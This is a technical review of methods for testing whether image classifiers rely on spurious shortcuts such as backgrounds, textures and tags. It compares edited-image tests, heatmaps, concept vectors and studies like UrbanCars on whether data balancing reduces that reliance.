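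The test has to change the bird as well as the background, because a network that answers "landbird" for every image never changes its prediction when the background changes. A network that relies on the bird should change its prediction often when the bird changes and rarely when the background does.

Neither the flip rate nor the change in probability is enough by itself to measure a change in reliance. In the example above, swapping the background flips the prediction for 34% of waterbirds before the labels are balanced and 16% afterwards, while the rate for landbirds rises from 5% to 16%. These rates change only because the threshold moved. The change in probability depends on the starting probability, so the same shift of 4 in log-odds can raise it from 0.12 to 0.88 or from 0.88 to 0.998.

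The shift in log-odds is the same before and after label balancing, but it grows when a network becomes more confident. If longer training doubles every score, the background's effect doubles from 4 to 8, even though no more predictions flip. The bird's effect also doubles, from 8 to 16, so the ratio of the background's effect to the bird's stays at 0.5. Developers can therefore use this ratio to compare networks that differ in confidence.

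Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, give a general definition for this kind of measurement. If a feature $C$ is either present (1) or absent (0), and $f(I)$ is the network's output for image $I$, the causal concept effect is

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}\left[f(I) \mid do(C=1)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(I) \mid do(C=0)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images, and $do(C=1)$ means putting the feature into every image and leaving everything else unchanged. Without the $do$, the formula would compare images that already have the feature with images that don't, and these usually differ in other ways.

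Goyal and colleagues show the difference with pictures of red and green bars, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In one version, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red. Even a perfect classifier that ignores colour will call 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars horizontal, so the simple comparison gives 0.2. The researchers measured 0.21 this way, but found an effect of 0.00 when they changed only the colour of each bar.

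They then tested the measure on networks that classified CelebA faces as women or men, with blond hair as the possible shortcut. They subsampled the training set to five levels of bias. At the 95-5 level, for example, 95% of the women and 5% of the men were blond. They could not photograph the same people again with different hair, so they approximated the true effect with StarGAN, an existing program that changes hair colour in photographs. For their own estimate, they trained a variational autoencoder, a type of image generator, to produce pairs of faces with the same underlying settings but different hair.

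| Blond women / blond men | StarGAN edits | Generated pairs | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.152 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.376 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.468 | 0.479 | 0.642 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.448 | 0.537 | 0.706 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.752 |

The simple comparison overestimates reliance at every level of bias, and at the weakest level its estimate is three times the StarGAN value. A developer who used it after balancing the training data would think that much of the reliance remained.

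The StarGAN values may be too low. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, so they could measure the true effect exactly. A second version of their method, which compares a real photograph with a generated copy in which the feature has changed, estimated the effect at 0.345, when it was actually 0.694. On CelebA, for the strongest bias, this version gave 0.513 and StarGAN gave 0.523. The two may share an error, because the StarGAN estimate also compares real photographs with generated copies.

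The causal concept effect averages signed changes, so it can hide reliance. If adding water raises the probability of "waterbird" in half of the images and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the effect is zero. Developers should therefore also report the average size of the change, ignoring its sign.

### How editing artefacts mislead

Editing an image usually changes more than the target feature. Cutting out an object leaves rough edges, and a generator may smooth away fine detail. If a network misclassifies the edited image because of these artefacts, developers may wrongly blame the new background. Artefacts can also hide reliance on the background. If a rim of the old background remains around the object, the network may use it to predict the right label.

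Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, dealt with this by comparing two sets of edited images. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish, to make a dataset called ImageNet-9. They cut out the objects and pasted each one onto a background from another photograph. In one set that photograph came from the same class as the object, and in the other from a random class. Both sets contain the same kinds of artefact, so the difference in accuracy between them measures reliance on what the background says about the class:

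$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{same class}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random class}}$$

The table gives the results for 50-layer networks trained on three versions of the dataset.

| Training images | Unedited test images | Same-class background | Random background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 20.2 |
| Edited, same-class backgrounds | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 23.0 |
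| Edited, random backgrounds | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | −0.2 |

For the network in the top row, accuracy is 32 points lower on images with random backgrounds than on unedited images. About 12 of those points are already lost with same-class backgrounds, so a developer who compared only the unedited and random-background images would overstate the network's reliance on backgrounds by more than half.

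Training on random backgrounds closed the gap. With 4,050 test images, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, so a gap of −0.2 can't be distinguished from zero. Familiarity with pasted objects doesn't explain the change, because the network in the middle row also trained on pasted objects, but with backgrounds that matched the class, and its gap did not shrink. Xiao and colleagues removed the link between background and class by replacing backgrounds, but developers can run the same test on a network trained with resampled data.

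Xiao and colleagues also tested the networks on backgrounds alone, covering the object with a strip of the surrounding scene. The network trained on unedited images was 40.5% accurate and the one trained on random backgrounds 14.6%, compared with 11.1% for guessing. But a network trained only on objects against plain black reached 22.6%, although its training images contained no scenery. They attribute this to the visible outline of the covered area, which reveals the object's size. Accuracy above chance on background-only images is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on backgrounds.

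Plain backgrounds can also distort the results, because few photographs have them and a network may react to the colour itself. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places each object on black, on white and on random noise that has less contrast at finer scales. If the results are similar on all three, the choice of background probably matters little.

The result also depends on the size of the object. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) pasted ImageNet objects at three sizes onto either a random background or their own background with the original object painted over. The results below are for a standard 50-layer network and objects in the centre of the image.

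| Share of the image covered | Own background | Random background | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 38.6% | 8.7% | 23% |
| 9/64 | 56.5% | 28.4% | 50% |
| 1/4 | 65.9% | 46.6% | 71% |

The network is the same in every row. A developer who tested the old network with small birds and the new one with large birds would find less reliance on the background even if the two networks were identical, so both need to be tested on the same edited images.

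Searching for the most misleading background gives a much higher failure rate than averaging over random ones. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network predict the background's class. This shows what a hostile user could achieve, but the figure grows with the number of backgrounds tried. If each background had an independent 1% chance of fooling the network, at least one of 200 would succeed for 87% of objects. Developers who use such a search to compare two networks should try the same backgrounds on both.

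### Opposing and removing features: the texture dispute

Some features, such as a cat's texture, can't be removed from an image without changing the rest of it. Researchers have instead used images whose texture and shape suggest different classes, or removed as much of one feature as they could. The two approaches have led to opposite conclusions about the same kind of network.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the texture of another, and started only from images that all four of their networks classified correctly. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for the 50-layer network ResNet-50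 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

These percentages exclude the many answers that matched neither feature. A network can have a high shape share and still recognise few of the images, so a comparison before and after balancing should include the number of answers that matched one of the two features.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to the images themselves. The repainting carries over colours and small shapes along with the texture. It also covers the background, so the texture fills far more of the image than the object's outline does. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Burgert and colleagues also argue that when two features conflict, a network may follow one because it is more conspicuous, even if the network doesn't need that feature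 to classify ordinary photographs.

The researchers therefore suppressed one feature at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy a network kept. To disrupt local shape, they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the squares. To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced, but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. People kept 98% and 76%, respectively. The researchers concluded that these networks rely mainly on local shape.

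This conclusion assumes that the two alterations are equally severe. By the researchers' own measures, shuffling left 18% of the original shape information, while the filter left 52% of the texture. The two measures use different scales, but they don't support this assumption. Cutting an image into squares also adds false edges, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both alterations on one scale. They described each image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated how well these separated 16 classes:

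$$J = \frac{\text{spread between the class averages}}{\text{spread within the classes}}, \qquad \text{damage} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

Damage is 0 if an alteration leaves the classes as separable as before and approaches 1 as the classes merge. The researchers blurred images to reduce texture, warped them to disrupt shape, and compared accuracy at equal damage. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that they relied more on texture than on shape.

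Something other than the matching may have reversed the result, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffled squares with smooth warping. At the settings they used for a first test, before any matching, four of the five networks already did worse with blurring than with warping. ResNet-50, for instance, kept 64% of its accuracy under blurring and 72% under warping.

Equal damage on the damage scale may not mean an equal loss of information about the class. The researchers fitted up to 512 dimensions to 800 clean images and then calculated the clean separation on those same images. With so many dimensions for so few images, part of that separation is probably due to chance patterns that almost any alteration would destroy.

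The conflict images show that these networks tend to classify by texture when it disagrees with shape. It is still unclear whether they rely more on texture than on shape in ordinary photographs, because results have varied with the method used to remove each feature.

Testing whether balancing changed a network is easier, because developers can apply one alteration, at one strength, to the same images for both the old and new networks. The alteration removes the same information each time, so they don't need a common scale for shape and texture. They do need to check that the new network hasn't trained on similar alterations, because that training could make it more robust to the test without changing what it relies on in normal images. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on repainted images, they took this precaution by using a different repainting technique for the test.

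### Does reliance follow the correlation?

If a correlation in the training data causes a network to rely on a feature, a stronger correlation should generally increase that reliance. Developers can check this by subsampling the training set so that, for example, 50%, 70%, 85% or 95% of the images have matching backgrounds, while keeping the number of images and the share of each label constant. They then train networks on each subsample and test them all on the same edited images.

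This series also tests the measurement itself. If measured reliance is high even at 50%, the cause may be editing artefacts, earlier training on ImageNet or a second shortcut. In the CelebA experiment by Goyal and colleagues, the effect of blond hair rose from 0.049 at the weakest bias to 0.523 at the strongest, although the 95-5 network had a slightly higher value than the 98-2 one. Differences that small may come from chance in training.

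Brown and colleagues developed a related method, shortcut testing, which varies how strongly a network encodes the suspected shortcut while keeping the training data the same. In their chest X-ray networks the suspected shortcut was the patient's age, so they gave each network a second output to predict age. By strengthening or reversing this output's influence on training, they made the internal features encode age more or less strongly. They measured the encoding with a linear probe. They used 25 settings with five training runs each, for 125 networks in total.

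They also measured how much each network's errors depended on age. They fitted one curve to the share of ill patients the network detected at each age and another to the share of healthy patients it wrongly flagged. The relative change in performance over ten years of age is roughly $e^{10s} - 1$, where $s$ is the average steepness of the two curves. If age acts as a shortcut, networks that encode it more strongly should have a larger $s$.

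The researchers checked whether the test worked by running it on three versions of the training data. The table shows the correlation between the probe's error and $s$. A negative correlation indicates a shortcut, because a larger error means the network encodes age more weakly.

| Training data | Age gap between ill and healthy patients | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Removed | 0.12 (not significant) |
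| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 |

The test found no shortcut with the balanced data, a weak one with the original data and a much clearer one with the biased data. An age gap of only three years was enough to produce a detectable shortcut. For the skin classifier, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, but the correlation of −0.18 was not significant (p = 0.07), though a weak shortcut remains possible.

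Brown and colleagues describe several limits of shortcut testing. It can detect a shortcut but does not measure how strongly a network relies on it. It is unreliable if the settings produce only a narrow range of encoding, or if some groups are too small to measure their error rates well. Weakening the encoding can also make a network worse at its main task, so they excluded networks with an AUC below 0.8.

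Training at several strengths of correlation is a more direct test than shortcut testing for developers who have already balanced their data, because it varies the same correlation that balancing changed. Shortcut testing is more useful when developers can't collect or discard enough images to vary the correlation.

### A short protocol

1. **Set aside the final test.** Before training, divide the images with known groups, and the edited images made from them, into one part for choosing settings and one part that nobody uses until the end. Suppose 50 settings all have a true accuracy of 85% on a group of 642 images. If their sampling errors were independent, the best of them would score about 88% by luck.
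2. **Train comparison networks.** Besides the ordinary and the balanced network, train one on data with only the labels balanced, and, if balancing discards images, one on a random subset of the same size. These show how much of the change comes from the threshold or from having less data.
3. **Use several seeds.** A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. Train at least five networks of each kind. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages of five has a 95% interval of about 2.9 points either way. With three of each, it is 4.5 points.
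4. **Edit both features.** Change the shortcut alone and then the primary feature alone, on the same images for every network. Record flips, changes in probability and shifts in log-odds. Include images edited in the same way but with the feature's value unchanged, to measure the effect of the editing.
5. **Include an unrelated feature.** Change something that has no link with the label, such as whether the bird faces left or right. Goyal and colleagues ran a check of this kind with a randomly assigned feature and found an effect of 0.003.
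6. **Check unedited images.** Report accuracy for every group on real photographs, since a network may behave differently on edited ones.

The measurements need to be read together:

| Effect of the background | Effect of the bird | Effect of the unrelated feature | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays or rises | Stays | The network relies less on the background |
| Falls | Falls in proportion | Falls in proportion | The network has become less confident |
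| Stays | Stays | Stays | Any gain in worst-group accuracy comes from a moved threshold |
| Falls | Stays | Rises | The network may have switched to another shortcut |

The effects in this table are shifts in log-odds. A heatmap of the pixels that influenced a prediction may suggest which edits to try, but testing whether the output depends on the feature requires making the edit.

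## Can heatmaps and concept vectors confirm the change?

Editing images takes work, so developers often use tools that don't require it. A heatmap marks the pixels calculated to have contributed to a prediction. A concept vector is a direction in the network's internal values that separates images with some property, such as water, from images without it. Researchers have tested these tools by training networks on data designed to make them rely on a particular feature, then checking whether the tools revealed it. Heatmaps were often misleading. Concept vectors did better, but only for visible shortcuts that the user already suspected.

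### What a heatmap shows

The simplest heatmap records how much a class's score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. If $h_k(x)$ is the score for class $k$, the value at pixel $(i,j)$ is the derivative

$$\frac{\partial h_k(x)}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

and the map displays its size at every pixel. SmoothGrad averages such maps over noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the derivatives along a path from a plain image, often black, to the real one. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the layers.

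A derivative measures the effect of only a very small change, so the simple heatmap can miss a feature the network relies on. Suppose a network raises the "waterbird" score as the total amount of water in an image increases, up to a limit. If an image has far more water than that, slightly changing any pixel has no effect, and the heatmap leaves the water blank even though replacing the whole background would lower the score. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem because its path includes darker versions of the image, where the total is still below the limit.

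A heatmap shows which parts of an image the network is sensitive to, but not which feature in those parts it relies on. Bright pixels along the waterline could mean that the network relies on the water or on the outline of the bird.

### How TCAV turns a direction into a score

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors and TCAV, a test based on them. To fit a vector for water, developers collect images with water and random images without it, then run both sets through the network. They train a linear classifier to separate the two sets using the network's internal values at one layer. The concept vector $v$ has length 1 and points at right angles to the classifier's boundary, towards the water images.

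The next step is to calculate how the score for class $k$ would change if the internal values $\phi(x)$ of an image moved slightly along $v$. TCAV is the share of the class's images for which the score would rise:

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(\phi(x)) \cdot v, \qquad \text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{images of class } k \text{ with } S(x) > 0}{\text{all images of class } k}$$

Any set of images produces a vector, so the vector may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep the result only if the average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5. TCAV doesn't require adding water to images or removing it, as measuring the causal concept effect does.

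TCAV uses only the sign of $S$, which makes it poor at measuring change. In the earlier example with two internal features, a network with final weights of 3 and −1 had the score $2b + 4c$, where $b$ stands for the bird and $c$ for the background. Suppose balancing changes the weights to 1.05 and 0.95, so the score becomes $2b + 0.1c$. The background now has a fortieth of its former influence. $S$ falls from 2.8 to 0.07, but it is still positive for every image, so TCAV is 100% both times. In earlier layers, $S$ varies between images and TCAV can fall between 0% and 100%, but it still counts a tiny positive effect the same as a large one. To detect a reduction in reliance, developers should also report the average size of $S$, which Kim and colleagues mention as an alternative.

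Statistical significance doesn't solve this problem. If TCAV scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 across independent runs, a mean of 0.52 over 500 runs would differ significantly from 0.5.

### The caption experiment

Kim and colleagues tested heatmaps and concept vectors on images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption at the bottom. In one training set, the caption always named the object. In three others, they replaced it with a random word in a fixed share of the images, up to all of them. They trained one network on each set and tested it on images without captions. They concluded that a network had used the picture if its accuracy stayed high, and the caption if its accuracy fell.

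For each class, the researchers fitted one concept vector for the picture and one for the caption. For cabs, accuracy without captions was high in all four networks, and the picture had a higher TCAV score than the caption. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture both rose as the captions became less reliable. The TCAV scores therefore reflected the researchers' change to the training data.

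The accuracy check is only approximate, as the researchers acknowledge. A network that can classify an image without a caption may still rely on a caption when there is one, as Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds networks did with backgrounds. Testing on images with the wrong caption would have been stricter.

Fifty people each looked at heatmaps from one of two networks, one trained with fully reliable captions and the other with fully random ones, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to that network. Their ratings identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident in wrong answers about as often as in right ones. The heatmaps came from two methods, and whenever one method led people to the right answer, the other didn't.

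### Can the tools reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects?

In the caption experiment, the people knew the caption might matter. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case in which the user doesn't know what to look for. They used photographs of dogs, X-rays of knees, and X-rays of hands labelled by stage of bone development. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class.

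The researchers judged the tools against a test that used edited images. To confirm that a network relied on the mark, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the marked class. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% moved, and "normal" if fewer than 10% moved for every mark and class.

They compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. All the heatmaps in the table come from images with a tag.

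| Heatmap method | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, normal network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag almost as much when the network didn't rely on it as when it did. For the dogs, the simple gradient was closer to the ideal map in the normal network than in the one that relied on the tag. A developer who saw a bright tag in such a map could easily conclude that balancing had failed when it had worked.

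On images without a tag, three of the four methods produced maps that were only weakly similar between the two kinds of network, with scores between 0.32 and 0.42. This difference doesn't reveal a tag, because those images contain no sign of one. Two networks can also produce different maps simply because they were trained separately. None of the methods reliably showed when a network was relying on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

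TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it did not detect the blur. Testing only medical concepts, such as the wrist or a finger joint, did not reveal the tag, because the scores for those concepts didn't differ significantly between the normal and the spurious networks. The researchers also tried influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affected a prediction. If the network relied on the tag, more of the top-ranked training images for a tagged test image had tags too, but a user would have to know to start from a tagged image.

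Finally, 200 people rated whether they would recommend using a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Tool | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, not told | Spurious network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
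| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who used TCAV and knew about the possible shortcuts rejected the spurious network. The tools may have helped the others somewhat, since people who had not been told about the possible shortcuts rated that network 3 whichever tool they used and 4 without a tool. But 3 is a neutral rating, and people who used influence functions also gave the normal network a 3.

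### Does a measure of internal features follow the bias?

Testing whether a tool can track a gradual change requires networks with different levels of bias, not just a single network that relies heavily on a tag. Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2018), in *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*, varied the bias in steps. They took ten pairs of attributes from CelebA and ten from SUN, a collection of scenes. For each pair, they removed a share of the images in which one attribute was present and the other absent. When they removed all of these images, the two attributes always appeared together or not at all. They trained 70 networks across all pairs and levels.

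Their measure compares the internal features that the network uses for the two attributes. Near a given image, they approximate each attribute's score by a weighted sum of internal values, keep only the most important ones, and calculate the cosine between the two lists of weights:

$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i \rVert\,\lVert v_j \rVert}$$

A value near 1 means the network uses mostly the same features for both attributes, and a value near 0 means it uses different ones. People also specify which attributes should be related and which, such as smiling and black hair, should not. The final figure is a KL divergence that measures how far the values across all training images depart from those expectations.

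This figure usually fell as Zhang and colleagues put the missing images back, but not in proportion to the bias. A small bias between heavy makeup and a pointy nose had a large effect, while a similar bias between being male and having an oval face had little. The number of exceptions in the training data is therefore a poor guide to how much a network's features have changed. The training sets also grew as the bias fell, so part of the improvement may have come from the extra images. Zhang and colleagues compared the figure with the bias in the data, not with reliance measured on edited images.

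The measure was more useful for finding groups that the network handled badly. On CelebA, accuracy was 34 points lower than usual on the five attribute combinations that the measure ranked as most suspicious, compared with 14 points lower on the five that the researchers chose by counting training images alone. The "wearing lipstick" attribute also ranked among the worst, although its error rate of 8.1% was below the average of 11.1%. The lipstick score hardly changed when the researchers covered or replaced the mouth on two faces, which is direct evidence of the problem that the measure had suggested.

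### What a concept vector may really represent

A vector fitted to images of water may also point towards whatever usually appears with water, so it can make a network seem to use water when it doesn't. In the two-feature example, the network with the score $2b$ ignores the background. Developers commonly compute the vector by subtracting the average internal features of land images from those of water images. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the water images show waterbirds but only 1.6% of the land images do, so this vector points towards waterbirds almost as much as towards water. Moving the full distance between the two averages raises the score by 3.3, and TCAV for water is 100%. If each bird appears equally often in both sets of images, moving between the averages doesn't change the score.

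Fitting a classifier instead of subtracting averages doesn't remove the problem in practice. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted vectors for 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses, in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. For each object, they collected images that the first vector had wrongly flagged as containing it, then fitted a second vector to separate these false alarms from other images without the object. Although none of its training images contained the object, the second vector detected it with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first vector and 50% for chance.

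The two vectors also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images, the accuracy of standard vectors fell from 83% to 55%. Artefacts from the editing may explain some of this drop, but the accuracy of vectors fitted to match the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59%. Moving along the standard vector for "dog" still raised the scores of dog breeds in about 70% of cases, compared with about 50% for most unrelated classes.

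The concept vector depends as much on the images without the concept as on those with it. If the vector is the difference between the two groups' averages, the same shift in either average moves it equally far. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that developers choose the images without the concept rather arbitrarily. They showed that an attacker could alter a vector to push the sensitivities $S$ of three CIFAR-10 classes up or down at will. They worked directly with the internal values, so this result shows the worst case, not how much results vary in ordinary use.

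In a more practical example, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found in *Explaining Explainability* that changing the non-concept images for a skin cancer classifier substantially changed what a vector meant. Hundreds of random sets don't help if they all come from the same unsuitable collection. For Waterbirds, the best comparison for images with water is images of the same birds on land. Nicolson and colleagues also recommend fitting vectors at several layers and checking whether a vector depends on where the concept appears in the image.

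### An agent that proposes its own hypotheses

TCAV tests only the concepts that someone thinks to try. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, a program built on a language model that proposes features to test. SAIA looks at images that the classifier scores highly, proposes a feature that might explain the scores, and generates or edits images to test it. Once it reaches a conclusion, it creates new images with and without the feature. If their scores don't differ enough, it starts another round, up to a limit of ten. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

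To test SAIA, the researchers built 130 classifiers, each with a known reliance on a chosen attribute. Each one combined an existing object detector with a second detector that lowered the score if the attribute was missing. A bird detector, for instance, gave a lower score if the bird wasn't on a beach. The researchers added these rules instead of training the classifiers on biased data, and such rules are probably easier to discover than a shortcut that a network has learned alongside many other features.

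The study doesn't give an overall success rate for its 130 classifiers. A language model compared SAIA's descriptions with those of three simpler methods. When classifiers relied strongly on an attribute, it judged SAIA's descriptions closer to the truth in about 60% of cases. Ten more classifiers each relied on two attributes. SAIA found both in four of the five classifiers that required them together, but in only one of the five where either was enough. The researchers think it tended to stop after finding the first. Developers who balance the data for one shortcut but leave another in it could likewise miss the second.

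SAIA also did worse on unusual associations, such as an apron detector that responded more to aprons worn by men, perhaps because the language model favoured common ones. In existing networks, it reported that CLIP recognised teachers partly by classroom backgrounds and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Nobody had built in either dependency, so there was no known answer to check these reports against. Scores on newly generated images supported both, though artefacts may have affected the scores.

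### Comparing the networks before and after balancing

An agent is most useful before balancing, when developers need a list of possible shortcuts, and again afterwards, when the new network may have switched to a different shortcut. It creates different images in each run, so developers can't directly compare scores from different runs. To compare the old and new networks, they need to turn the agent's suggestions into one fixed set of edited images and test both networks on it.

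Adebayo and colleagues advise computing heatmaps on images that contain the suspected mark, for the class associated with that mark. A map for another class could easily fail to show it. Guided Backpropagation is unsuitable for checking last-layer retraining. The same researchers cite earlier findings that methods of this type respond very little to the weights of the higher layers, so the maps could look the same before and after retraining even if the network's reliance on the mark had changed a great deal.

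Concept vectors can give supporting evidence of a change if developers compare the size of the effect. $S$ along a vector of length 1 depends on the scale of the internal features, as Deng and colleagues' penalty does. Developers can avoid this by keeping the vector at its original length, which is the distance between the two averages. As with edited images, they should compare the background's effect with the bird's. Last-layer retraining doesn't change the internal features, so they can use the same vectors for both networks. If the whole network has changed, they have to fit new vectors to the same images, and a difference in $S$ may then come from the new vectors rather than a change in reliance.

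If the concept vector and the edited images disagree, the edited images are usually the better guide, as long as editing artefacts have little effect. They test how the network responds to an actual change of background, whereas a concept vector can produce internal values that no real image would.

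## What does balancing cost, and when does it create a new problem?

Balancing can make a network rely less on the background and still leave it worse in practice. The network may depend on another shortcut, or on unlabelled traces of the one the developers balanced. It may also miss more patients in one group, or stop using a cue that carried real information about the label.

### Does another shortcut take over?

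Li, Evtimov and colleagues built UrbanCars, the set of city and country cars, to study two shortcuts at once (*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, 2022). In the training pictures, the background and the nearby object each match the type of car 95% of the time. The paper's 2023 supplement lists 4,000 training pictures of each type of car, so only about 10 of each type have both a mismatched background and a mismatched object.

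The researchers report how far accuracy on unusual pictures falls below a weighted average. Converted into accuracies, their results are:

| Training | Unusual background only | Unusual object only | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Subsampled by background | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Subsampled by object | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Subsampled by both | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

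Balancing the background lowered accuracy by 30 points on cars with an unusual object, and balancing the object lowered it by 49 points on cars with an unusual background. Li and colleagues conclude that suppressing one shortcut makes the network rely more on the other.

A drop in accuracy on pictures where only the object is unusual doesn't by itself show that balancing made the network rely more on the object. In these pictures, the background supports the right label. If the network stops using the background, nothing offsets the misleading object, and accuracy falls even if the object influences the score no more than before.

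A rough calculation can separate the two explanations. It assumes that the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that the car, the background and the object each shift the score by a fixed amount. Each group's accuracy then gives the average distance of its scores from the decision boundary, and comparing the groups gives the size of each shift, both in standard deviations.

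| Training | Effect of car | Effect of background | Effect of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Subsampled by background | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Subsampled by object | 0.64 | 1.11 | 0.04 |
| Subsampled by both | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Balancing the background hardly changed the effect of the object, so most of the 30-point loss came from losing the background as a cue. Balancing the object, however, increased reliance on the background by about 40% and weakened the effect of the car by a third. The smaller training set may explain some of these changes, since subsampling to balance one shortcut leaves about 800 of the 8,000 pictures.

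Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works out when this loss of support causes errors. In his linear model, the shortcuts are independent of each other within each label. If the primary feature has predictivity $p$ and shortcut $j$ has predictivity $\rho_j$, the classifier is right on a group when

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \sum_{j\ \text{helps}} \ln\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j} - \sum_{j\ \text{misleads}} \ln\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j} > 0$$

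where the sums include only shortcuts that still predict the label in the training data. Take a primary feature that is right 90% of the time, worth 2.2, and two shortcuts that are right 95% of the time, worth 2.9 each. A picture with a misleading background and a helpful object scores 2.2, so the classifier gets it right. Balancing the object lowers the score to −0.7, which is an error, although the weight on the background is the same as before. For pictures where both shortcuts mislead, the score rises from −3.7 to −0.7.

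In this model, balancing another shortcut can harm individual groups but never lowers worst-group accuracy. The UrbanCars results fit this pattern, since the lowest figure in each subsampled row is above 28.4%. Developers don't always have to balance every shortcut. A primary feature that is right 99% of the time is worth 4.6, so one remaining shortcut worth 2.9 can't outweigh it.

Alavi drafted the proofs with AI tools and then checked the theorems by simulation. He also tested the prediction on deep networks, editing the training pictures instead of resampling them. On a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut, removing the link between background and label lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing the link between watermark and label lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy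 rose from 66.5% to 93.4% when he removed only the background's link, to 85.8% when he removed only the watermark's, and to 98.2% when he removed both.

The losses were much larger in networks that he trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs, with four artificial shortcuts. When he removed a helpful shortcut while a misleading one remained, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points. With eight shortcuts, removing four lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. The animal was a weaker cue than any of the shortcuts in these pictures, so the result is probably more extreme than it would be in most real datasets.

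The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and adding a similar watermark to test pictures lowered the accuracy of a standard 50-layer network from 76.1% to 49.4%. Li and colleagues found that training on pictures with altered textures or backgrounds made the network rely more on the watermark. After either change, adding the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 for the standard network. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the six-point difference is three pictures.

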